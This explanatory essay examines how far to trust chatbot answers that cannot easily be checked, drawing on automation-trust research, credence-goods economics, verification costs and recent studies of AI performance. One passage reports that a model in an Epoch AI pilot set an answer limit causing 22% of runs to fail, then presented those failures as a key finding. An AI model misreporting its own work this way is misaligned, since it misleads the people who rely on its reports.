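# How far to trust a chatbot when its answer cannot be checked

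## What it means to trust a chatbot the right amount

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to questions and requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, run on large language models, which are programs that learned to produce text from a very large amount of writing. People ask chatbots about problems they used to take to separate experts, such as a program that crashes, a rash, a lease or a quarrel with a sister. They then have to decide how far to act on the reply, and they have much more evidence to judge it by for some requests than for others.

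Suppose someone sends two requests to the same chatbot. First, she pastes in a short program that should add up her invoices but stops with an error. The chatbot returns a corrected version, which she can run before she depends on it. If it finishes, she can total one month by hand and compare. This test takes a few minutes and doesn't rely on the chatbot's assurance, though the program may still mishandle an invoice she didn't try.

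Then she describes two years of arguments with her partner and asks whether to leave. The reply is just as well written. She can find out a few things about it before she acts: whether it has her facts straight, whether a friend who knows them both sees it the same way, whether a remark about the tenancy is correct. She cannot find out whether leaving would turn out better than staying. Even afterwards she will have lived through only one of the two. So the first answer is verifiable, meaning that she can test it against something independent of the chatbot, at a bearable cost and before acting, and the central advice in the second is not. (Many questions fall somewhere between these.)

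### Trust, reliance and calibration

Pilots, ships' officers and factory operators had to make a similar decision about how far to trust automation decades before chatbots, and most of the vocabulary comes from research on them. In a review of that research, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) use "misuse" to mean relying on automation too much and "disuse" to mean neglecting it, commonly because of false alarms. They use "abuse" to mean designers and managers automating a job without due regard for how the people in it will then perform.

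Both misuse and disuse have done damage. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving an autopilot switched on or acting on a chatbot's answer. Trust and reliance often go together, but other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to set it up. Operators who doubted their own skill relied more on the automatic controller, while those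 who were confident in themselves and wary of the system preferred to work by hand. Someone might also rely on a chatbot without trusting it much, for example by following medical advice they doubt because their next appointment is three weeks away.

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See add functional specificity, which matters a good deal for chatbots. It is the degree to which trust follows the capability of each function instead of the system as a whole. A person's trust has low functional specificity if they consider a chatbot "pretty reliable" on everything from invoices to marriage, even if that rating is fair on average.

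People can make this kind of distinction. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. But those operators had the advantage that the controllers were distinct and a fault showed up in the running of the plant. A chatbot handles every subject through the same text box and in much the same manner, and a user may never find out that its advice about a marriage was bad. These differences give us reason to expect trust to spread more easily between subjects than it did between controllers.

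None of this is a reason to trust chatbots more in general, or less. Lee and See's advice to engineers begins "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and blanket suspicion is no better a goal. In one experiment they cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, against 18.7% for those who scored low. The result surprised researchers, and one experiment should not carry much weight, but it is a reason not to assume that wary people have good judgment about when to trust automation.

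### One hundred answers

Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right answers they reject. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, which requires some way to tell them apart.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Her under-reliance, the share of right answers she rejects, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Her over-reliance, the share of wrong answers she accepts, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. She decides correctly 80 times, accepting 76 right answers and rejecting 4 wrong ones. Someone who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also decide correctly 80 times. Her scrutiny doesn't increase her number of correct decisions because she rejects as many right answers as wrong ones.

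| How the user behaves | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Scrutinises, as in the example | 76 | 16 | 80% | 5% | 80 |
| Rejects half of all answers at random | 40 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Scrutinises and catches most errors | 76 | 4 | 20% | 5% | 92 |

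The user who rejects half of all answers, right or wrong, has cut over-reliance from 80% to 50% but is far worse off. If a campaign told people to trust chatbots less and was judged only by over-reliance, this change would count as progress.

A general condition lies behind the table. Write *p* for the share of answers that are right, *o* for over-reliance and *u* for under-reliance. The user's share of correct decisions is *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*), while accepting everything gives *p*. Scrutiny therefore pays only if (1 − *o*)/*u* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). In words, the user must reject wrong answers at a rate that exceeds her rate of rejecting right ones by more than the odds that an answer is right. At 80% accuracy those odds are 4 to 1, and the user in the example rejects 20% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, which is exactly 4 to 1. At 95% accuracy she would need to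 beat 19 to 1. As a chatbot gets better, second-guessing it on instinct becomes harder to justify, and a real test of the answer becomes more valuable relative to a hunch. (The count treats all mistakes as equally costly, which they plainly are not when one of the 16 concerns chest pain.)

Real people can do worse than the user in the example. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with ordinary experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Participants received advice from a language model that had been given the photographs and specifications. Three automotive experts determined the correct verdicts, and the researchers picked the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Participants would have scored 75% if they had accepted every verdict, but they judged correctly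 in only 62% to 67% of cases, depending on how much information the display included. They overrode the advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right verdict with a wrong one.

With the barest display, participants accepted 68% of right verdicts and overrode 44% of wrong ones. With the fullest, which added separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications and an explanation for each, they accepted 77% of right verdicts but overrode only 35% of wrong ones. Their scores went up, but Mishra and colleagues found no sign that they had become better at telling good advice from bad. They agreed more often whether the advice was right or wrong, which raises scores when the advice is right three times in four. On a set of questions where the advice was mostly wrong, the same display would have lowered their scores.

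Trusting a chatbot too little can also be the bigger problem. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a 2026 study of human-computer question answering, teams failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with a correct one. More caution would have addressed the smaller of those two problems. But when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, teams were misled more than 10% of the time.

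Those percentages have a different base from the ones in the table because they depend on what people thought before they saw the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that a simple count of acceptances cannot separate advice that changed someone's mind from advice that matched a view they already held. If the user in the example already had the right view in 60 of her 76 good acceptances, the chatbot improved at most 16 of her decisions. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people first answered alone, then saw the advice and could revise their answers. For advice that people take in part, researchers have a graded measure called the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which a person's answer shifts towards the AI's.

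Ratings of trust are a poor substitute for either measure. Raees and Papangelis note that a person can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them, and chatbots tend to agree.

All of these measures need a ground truth, an agreed standard for marking each answer right or wrong. In the car study, three experts provided it. Nobody can sort a hundred answers about whether to leave a partner into 80 right and 20 wrong. Rejecting a bad answer also achieves less in such cases. Someone who rejects a wrong "overpriced" is left with "reasonable", which is correct, but a woman who rejects bad advice about her relationship still has to work out what to do.

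### How developers train chat models

The way developers build chat models gives some reason to expect reliability to vary between her two requests. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of text, including web pages, books and program code, to predict each next fragment more accurately. The model can then continue almost any document plausibly, but this stage rewards likely wording, whether or not it is true. Developers then train the model on example conversations and on ratings. Human raters, or other models that follow written guidelines, compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. Commonly, a separate model learns to predict those choices, and developers adjust the chat model towards answers that score well. Developers can mark some tasks automatically instead, by running a program's tests or checking a sum against the known result. The model can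 attempt huge numbers of these problems, and training reinforces whatever worked.

Repairing the invoice program is close to the tasks that are marked automatically. Advice about the partner was shaped largely by human writing on relationships and by the opinions of raters, who read the answers but never learned what happened to the couples. The advice can still be good, because much of that writing is sensible and a thoughtful rater can recognise a careless answer. But success at one kind of task is weak evidence of success at the other, and calibration means matching trust to reliability, which has not been measured for the relationship question.

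### How many people ask

Many people still ask chatbots for personal advice. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, in which 49% said they use chatbots. Of all adults, 20% use them for medical advice (42% of chatbot users), 20% for diet and fitness information (40% of users), 10% for emotional support or advice (20% of users) and 4% for companionship (8% of users). One in five adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with about one in ten of those aged 30 to 49. The survey had no separate item for decisions about careers or relationships, so it does not show how common the question about the partner is. Company logs, such as those Claude's developer Anthropic used to count guidance-seeking conversations, measure the number of conversations, not the number of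 people.

Distrust is common too. Gottfried and colleagues found that 45% of people who do not use chatbots gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason, though 60% cited lack of interest.

A second Pew survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026, asked about health in more detail. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter use them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. February's figure was 20%, but that survey asked a single question about "medical advice" and June's offered a list, so the difference does not show a jump in four months. Of the health users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. These ratings measure satisfaction rather than accuracy,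 since someone who could not check a diagnosis would probably find it helpful whether it was right or wrong.

The public is more pessimistic about emotional uses. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 39% of adults think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help. The figures are 36% and 17% for depression, and 29% and 22% for stress. About three in ten were unsure about each use. Among adults under 30, the group most likely to seek emotional support from a chatbot, 49% expect harm when people use chatbots for loneliness.

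An earlier survey by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America gives some idea of who has access to another opinion. The center surveyed more than 5,500 US adults between October and December 2025, and one in four reported using AI for physical or mental health information. According to HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026), more than half said they use it before or after seeing a doctor, who could correct a mistake. But of those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they could not afford one.

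## Deciding whether an answer can be checked

Whether an answer can be checked depends on the person as well as the question. If a chatbot gives two people the same answer about a rash, the one with a doctor's appointment next week can ask the doctor whether it was right, but the one who asked the chatbot because she couldn't afford an appointment may have nobody to ask. For most questions, users can tell whether an answer can be checked by working out who could check it, when, and against what.

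The user doesn't have to check the answer herself. If she can't follow a lease, a housing adviser probably can, so the chatbot's reading of it can still be checked as long as she sees the adviser before she signs. A later visit may help her with her next lease, but it would be too late for this one.

She has to check the answer against something independent of the chatbot. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is not an independent check, and asking a different one is only partly independent. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) argues that using one language model to verify another is circular when verifying an answer is almost as hard as producing it, because it is unclear how much credibility the second model adds. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray reports a warning from the researchers Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu that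 systems with the same assumptions can reinforce the same errors. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, pairs of systems that agreed on a wrong answer misled some teams. She learns more when two chatbots contradict each other than when they agree, because at least one of them must then be wrong.

### Easy to propose, hard to test

A sudoku may take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this gap the asymmetry of verification. In his examples, a team of engineers needs years to write a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. In his most extreme example, anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether that diet is good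 for people in general would take years.

Preparation can make checking easier. Someone with an answer key can mark a competition problem that she couldn't solve, and a programmer with a good set of test cases doesn't have to read the code line by line. Once the woman with the invoices has totaled one month by hand, she can test every later version of the program against that total.

Wei then connects checking with training. According to what he calls verifier's law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to the ease of verifying it. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

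- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- A check takes no more than a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions from better to worse.

The invoice program does well on all five. Its tests run in seconds, thousands of them can run side by side, and versions of the program can be ranked by the share of tests they pass, though the tests may miss an unusual invoice. The diet does badly on most of them. Each trial takes years and needs many volunteers, some of whom will cheat, and people differ in how they respond to food. A fast and accurate check lets developers make many well-aimed adjustments to the model during training, while a diet trial would give them one noisy result every few years.

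The law is a rule of thumb, and Wei does not measure the proportion. His main evidence is that most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the solved benchmarks would be easy to verify even if models were just as good at tasks that are hard to verify. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) present evidence that benchmarks lean heavily towards abilities that models have already mastered. They find that social reasoning, emotional intelligence and metacognition (judging one's own thinking) go largely unmeasured, and they propose that a missing training signal explains why models' abilities are so uneven. These unmeasured abilities are much of what a person needs to give good advice about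 a marriage.

Wei's prediction about tasks that are easy to check has held up well in mathematics, where programs can check each step of a formal proof. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) remark on how quickly AI is now solving extremely complex open problems.

Developers and users cannot always check the same tasks. A developer can collect thousands of tax questions with known answers and train a model on them. A user asking about her own return has no answer key, so she may be unable to check a reply even when it is very reliable. But she can tell at a glance whether a draft message to her brother sounds like her, which no developer has a test for.

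The worrying cases are questions such as whether to leave a partner, where neither the developers nor the user has a standard for judging the answer. Without one, developers had difficulty correcting the model, and the user will struggle to catch its mistakes. Users also can't complain about mistakes they don't notice, so developers get no reports to act on. Models may therefore be weakest where users are least able to notice mistakes. This is an inference from how training works, and it could be wrong for particular subjects.

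The kind of mistake matters too. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of one of the strongest current models, Mollick (2026) writes that the model's unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (invented facts) and is therefore harder to describe. A user who has learned to watch for made-up references may be guarding against a weakness that matters less than it did.

### Goods that buyers can never judge

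Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them, if ever. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspecting them before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer has to consume first. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even afterwards. Car repairs are the usual example.

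Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, explains why using a service doesn't show whether the expert's advice was right. New brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones needed replacing, and a patient whose appendix was removed unnecessarily also feels fine. A bad outcome doesn't prove that the expert was wrong either, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was sound at the last check-up.

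All three kinds turn up in chatbot answers. A citation is a search good, because the user can open the cited page before she relies on it. A recipe is an experience good, and a bad one spoils a dinner. The advice about her partner is a credence good, since however the year goes, she won't learn what the other choice would have brought. Advice on a job offer is only partly an experience good. After some months she will know what the job is like, but she will never know what the job she turned down would have been like, and few people can sample employers the way a wine drinker tries different bottles.

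Whether a service is a credence good depends partly on the buyer. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary. It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than doctors and their families were. This doesn't prove that a third more operations took place than people needed, because doctors' families may be healthier or warier of surgery. But it fits the idea that people who can check advice receive different advice, or act on it differently.

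Most of this literature is about fraud, so it applies less closely to chatbots. A mechanic earns more by replacing an engine that only needed adjusting, whereas a chatbot usually has nothing similar to sell. But the customer's difficulty is much the same. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) model a competitive market in which customers cannot assess the service before or after they buy it, and find no equilibrium free of fraud. The result doesn't fully apply to chatbots, because suppliers in the model can profit from cheating. But chatbot users who can't tell good advice from bad also can't reward the better chatbot by switching to it.

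Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the folk advice that when a mechanic says he has to replace a part, the customer should ask him to put the old one in the trunk so that there is something to inspect. A chatbot user can do the same by asking which paragraph of the tax code supports a claim, then reading that paragraph on the government's own site.

### Why an answer resists checking

People often call a question "subjective" when they mean only that the answer is hard to check. An answer can be hard to check for at least six reasons, and each calls for a different response.

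Checking an answer may take too much work. *LLM's Verification Problem* gives the example of a translated paragraph, which one can only really verify by translating it again. Or the check may require expertise that the user lacks. Someone who doesn't read Portuguese can't check a translation into Portuguese, however long she spends on it, but a Portuguese friend could do it easily. In both cases the correct answer exists and somebody could find it. Developers can also pay experts to mark such answers, so there is more reason to expect models to improve on them than on questions with no standard for judging answers.

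Other answers can be checked only after the decision has to be made. A forecast of house prices will eventually prove right or wrong, but a buyer has to decide this spring. She can use records of past forecasts to judge how far to trust such forecasts in general, though not to test this one. If she can't wait, she may be able to make a smaller or more reversible choice, such as renting for a year.

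Some answers can't be checked even by waiting, because there is no record of what would have happened otherwise. A large trial could show that the bison-and-broccoli diet lengthens lives on average, but a woman who followed it and lived to 90 still wouldn't know whether it had added any years to her life. Averages are a reasonable substitute for that missing record when many people face similar decisions. They are less useful to someone choosing between two particular people or two particular towns.

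An answer may also depend on facts that the chatbot has heard from only one side. When a user describes two years of arguments with her partner, the chatbot has only her account. It may reason correctly from that account and still give bad advice, because she left out something her partner would have mentioned right away. A more capable model might ask better questions, but it would not fix this. Her partner, or a friend who knows them both, might supply the missing facts.

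Finally, there may be no agreed standard for judging an answer. Two sensible people could have every relevant fact about a job in another city, including how things would turn out, and still disagree about whether the salary is worth living far from ageing parents. The user has to decide what matters to her, and a chatbot can at most help her see what she would be giving up.

Several of these reasons often apply at once. Advice about the partner is hard to check for at least four of them. The result comes late, nobody can see what would have happened if the person had acted differently, the chatbot has heard only one side of the story, and there is no agreed standard for judging the advice.

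### Six requests

The table applies the three sorting questions to requests that an ordinary user might make in one week.

| Request | Who could check | When | Against what | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a program that totals invoices | The user | Before relying on it | A month she has totalled by hand | Unusual invoices that she didn't try |
| Give a citation for a claim | The user | Before using it | The cited page | The source may exist and not support the claim |
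| Say whether a tax rule covers a home office | The user in part, a tax adviser more fully | Before filing | Official guidance and the law | Expertise in applying the rule to her case |
| Say whether a changing mole is harmless | A doctor | After an examination, and perhaps a biopsy | The mole itself and the tissue | Expertise, and harm if she waits |
| Advise on a job offer | The user for pay and terms, nobody for the whole | Terms before signing, the rest months later or never | The contract, then her own experience | Lateness and the missing counterfactual |
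| Offer comfort after a death | Only the user, and only in part | At once for how she feels, later or never for whether it did her good | Her own sense of relief | No agreed standard |

The user can't check the chatbot's answer about either the mole or the job offer, but the two cases call for different treatment. A doctor can find out whether the mole is harmless, with a biopsy if necessary, so being unable to check the chatbot's answer is a reason to see one, whatever the answer was. No comparable test exists for the job offer. A careers adviser could only give her another opinion, though it might be better than the chatbot's.

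Opening a citation's link can confirm only that the page exists. The user still has to read enough of the page to see whether it supports the claim.

The request for comfort is unusual because the user can judge part of the answer better than any expert. She knows whether the words helped her through the evening, but she can't tell from that relief alone whether turning to a chatbot every evening is good for her.

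### Requests that mix both kinds

Most requests call for both claims that can be checked and claims that cannot. Suppose the user does decide to consider a divorce and asks the chatbot what to do. In one paragraph, and in the same tone throughout, the chatbot may tell her how courts divide a house, how long the process takes, how nine-year-olds tend to cope and whether she would be happier on her own. A lawyer can check the first two claims. Published research can help check the third, but only for children on average, and nobody can check the fourth.

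It therefore makes more sense to sort individual claims than whole requests. Suppose the chatbot advises her to stay in the house for now because moving out would weaken her legal claim to it. She can ask a lawyer whether that is true where she lives. If it is false, she can disregard that reason for staying. If it is true, she has a good reason to stay for now, but she has learned nothing about whether to end the marriage. Checking claims can undermine a conclusion that depends on them, but it can't establish a conclusion that also depends on something else.

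Even the points of law cannot be fully checked without the facts of her case. How a court would treat the house may depend on who paid for it and when, which she and her husband may remember differently.

Tasks that look fully checkable also contain parts that are not. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) mentions a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that software maintainers would not accept many of the code changes that pass the automated tests of SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark. Whether code passes the tests can be checked, but whether a team would want to keep it is partly a matter of judgment. Whether it can be checked is therefore a useful first question to ask about each claim, but a poor way to separate computing from the rest of life.

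### Whether models are worse at open-ended work

If verifier's law is roughly right, models should do worse on open-ended tasks than on tasks with a clear test. Researchers have looked for this gap mainly in professional work, especially AI research, where they can find experts willing to grade the results. None of the studies below measured advice about a job or a marriage, so they are only indirect evidence about such advice.

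In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in November that there is a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their evidence is an experiment that all three worked on.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for running experiments. The researchers who had written the two unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents had done all of the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both of the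 agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents proposed directions close to the human authors' own, but discarded them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. They also had AI review their drafts, and the reviews identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on in the same direction. They seem to have been able to recognise a weakness without knowing what to do about it. A user who asks a chatbot to criticise its own advice may likewise get the same recommendation with more qualifications.

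Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a summary for general readers, team members add that they are known for a particular position in this debate, which could influence how they conduct the research. But a run on one of the two questions with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and different supporting software reproduced nearly all of the same failures.

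Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly and marked the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Someone who saw only the write-up might well have believed that finding.

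In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested newer models in November, and none met the employee standard. That standard is strict, and Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If Epoch removes the tasks that models have mastered, the models will always seem to be failing at the rest.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests judgment directly by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. With no independent fact to mark the answers against, the test used the opinions of experienced researchers, who scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal. Estimated agreement between researchers was 53% before discussion and 68% afterwards for opinions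 held with strong confidence. Keeping only the pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score left 92 pairs and raised agreement to 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time.

Someone who tossed a coin for each of 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best model was at the edge of the range expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were at the frontier on general tests of agents. These results show no sign that this kind of judgment improved along with the models' other abilities. But the test measures agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose marks when it disagreed with them. One reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong also estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes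 on each proposal and objected that the models used very little computation, too little in either case for a considered opinion.

Models did much better in another test. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had each model design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts and was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient in its use of experimental computing (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. In political economy, Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

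These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differed. In *TasteVal*, somebody else had chosen the problem and each attempt received a score, while the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) complicates this a little. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with what human researchers went on to publish, and found that the models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches, though resemblance to later papers is a loose measure of quality. Opus 5.5 is also newer than Opus 4.8, and until someone repeats the experiment of Kirgis and colleagues with Opus 5.5, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from having a score to aim at.

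Length and messiness alone don't make a task too hard for an agent. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, a task with many steps and a clear endpoint. It needed human help only once, after it lost track of where it had stored some credentials.

The gap may also come partly from how people measure it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes one task, reproducing an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety, given to 12 models released over three years. Nearly every attempt failed until GPT-5, so grading them only as correct or incorrect made the ability seem to appear suddenly. Grading them against a list of 14 requirements showed that the models had been improving since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that there would have been almost nothing to grade,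 and the task itself would have looked impossible to check. Models could be improving at giving advice in the same hidden way. But the author could write the 14 requirements because a correct version of the experiment was already known. It is hard to see who could write such a list for the decision to leave a marriage, though a family lawyer could write one for the legal part of a divorce.

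## Deciding whether a check is worth making

Coding and looking things up are safer uses of a chatbot than life advice only if someone checks the result. If the woman with the invoices never totals a month by hand, an error in the repaired program does her as much harm as if no test existed. Verifier's law gives some reason to expect the model to do better on tasks that can be checked, but the rest of her protection comes from checking the result herself.

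A user can't check everything a chatbot says, so she needs some way to choose what to check. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contain a claim worth checking.

### A rule for checking

Two papers from 2023, one by Vasconcelos and colleagues and one by Fok and Weld, are the origin of the cost account of checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues treated over-reliance as partly a choice, in which people skip a check when the effort seems greater than the benefit. Fok and Weld argued that an AI system's explanation helps people decide well mainly when it makes the answer easier to verify. The same reasoning gives a simple rule for a single answer. Check it when

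*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, whereas in the earlier formula for scrutiny it was the share of answers that are right. *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error in time, and *c* is the cost of checking.

The rule comes from comparing two expected losses. If she doesn't check, her expected loss is *p* × *L*. If she does, it is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, because the check itself uses up *c* and she still loses *L* whenever it misses an error. Checking gives the smaller expected loss exactly when *p* × *L* × *d* is greater than *c*.

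Suppose the invoice program has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, and an error would cost her £500 in unbilled work. Totalling a month by hand would take £5 worth of her time and catch nine errors in ten. The check would then save her £45 on average (0.1 × 0.9 × £500) at a cost of £5. These numbers are illustrative.

She doesn't need to know *p* exactly. The check is worth making if *p* is greater than *c*/(*L* × *d*), which here is about 1.1%. So she should total the month unless she has good evidence that such programs are right about 99 times in 100. If *p* fell to 1%, the check would save only £4.50 on average and she could skip it, but she should still make it for a program that handles £5,000.

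The rule leaves out false alarms. If she makes a mistake in her own addition, she may reject a program that works and spend an afternoon repairing it. A fuller version would add the expected cost of false alarms to *c*. The rule also treats a 1 in 10 chance of losing £500 as no worse than a certain loss of £50, so someone who couldn't afford to lose £500 should check more often than the rule implies.

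### When a check would catch almost nothing

Now let *d* fall, as it does when the request is for advice about her life.

| Situation | *p* | *L* | *d* | *c* | Saved by checking (*p* × *L* × *d*) | Expected loss without a check (*p* × *L*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice program, one month totalled by hand | 0.1 | £500 | 0.9 | £5 | £45 | £50 |
| Advice with errors that a check would seldom catch | 0.1 | £500 | 0.1 | £5 | £5 | £50 |
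| Advice with errors that a check would almost never catch | 0.1 | £500 | 0.01 | £5 | £0.50 | £50 |
| The same advice, tried first in a small, reversible step | 0.1 | £50 | 0.01 | £5 | £0.05 | £5 |

In the third row checking is pointless, since she would pay £5 to save 50p. But her expected loss is still £50. It would be a mistake to conclude that because an answer isn't worth checking it is safe to act on. (For advice with no agreed standard, *p* has no firm meaning either. She can read it as the chance that she would come to regret following the advice.)

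She can still reduce *L*, what she loses if the advice is bad, by taking a small, reversible step first. If the chatbot advises her to leave her partner, she could spend three weeks at her sister's before she gives up the tenancy. If it advises her to change careers, she could take an evening course before she resigns. She may also learn something from the step while she can still turn back. She has to make sure that it is reversible, since moving out of a shared house might affect her legal claim to it.

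She can also ask a friend who knows both partners, who is more likely to catch a mistake than she is, however much she rereads. A big decision can justify asking even when the chance of catching a mistake is small. With £20,000 at stake, *p* at 0.1 and a 5% chance that the friend spots the problem, the conversation is worth £100, which is enough to justify spending an evening on it. She has to rely entirely on lowering the stakes only when *d* is close to zero for everyone she could ask.

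### How often lookups go wrong

She needs some idea of *p* to use the rule on a factual question. The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several tests of chatbots' answers to questions about voting, a subject with clear answers, firm deadlines and official sources to check against.

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, covers a test of seven chatbots that Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, with web search switched on. They marked the chatbots' answers against full answers they had written beforehand from official sources. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers Forum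 AI's study of four chatbots.

| Test | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| McQue, seven chatbots, October | Wrong or outdated on voting logistics | 13.9% |
| The same test | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, six chatbots, June, in English | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| The same test | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| Bloomberg, four chatbots, published in May | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |

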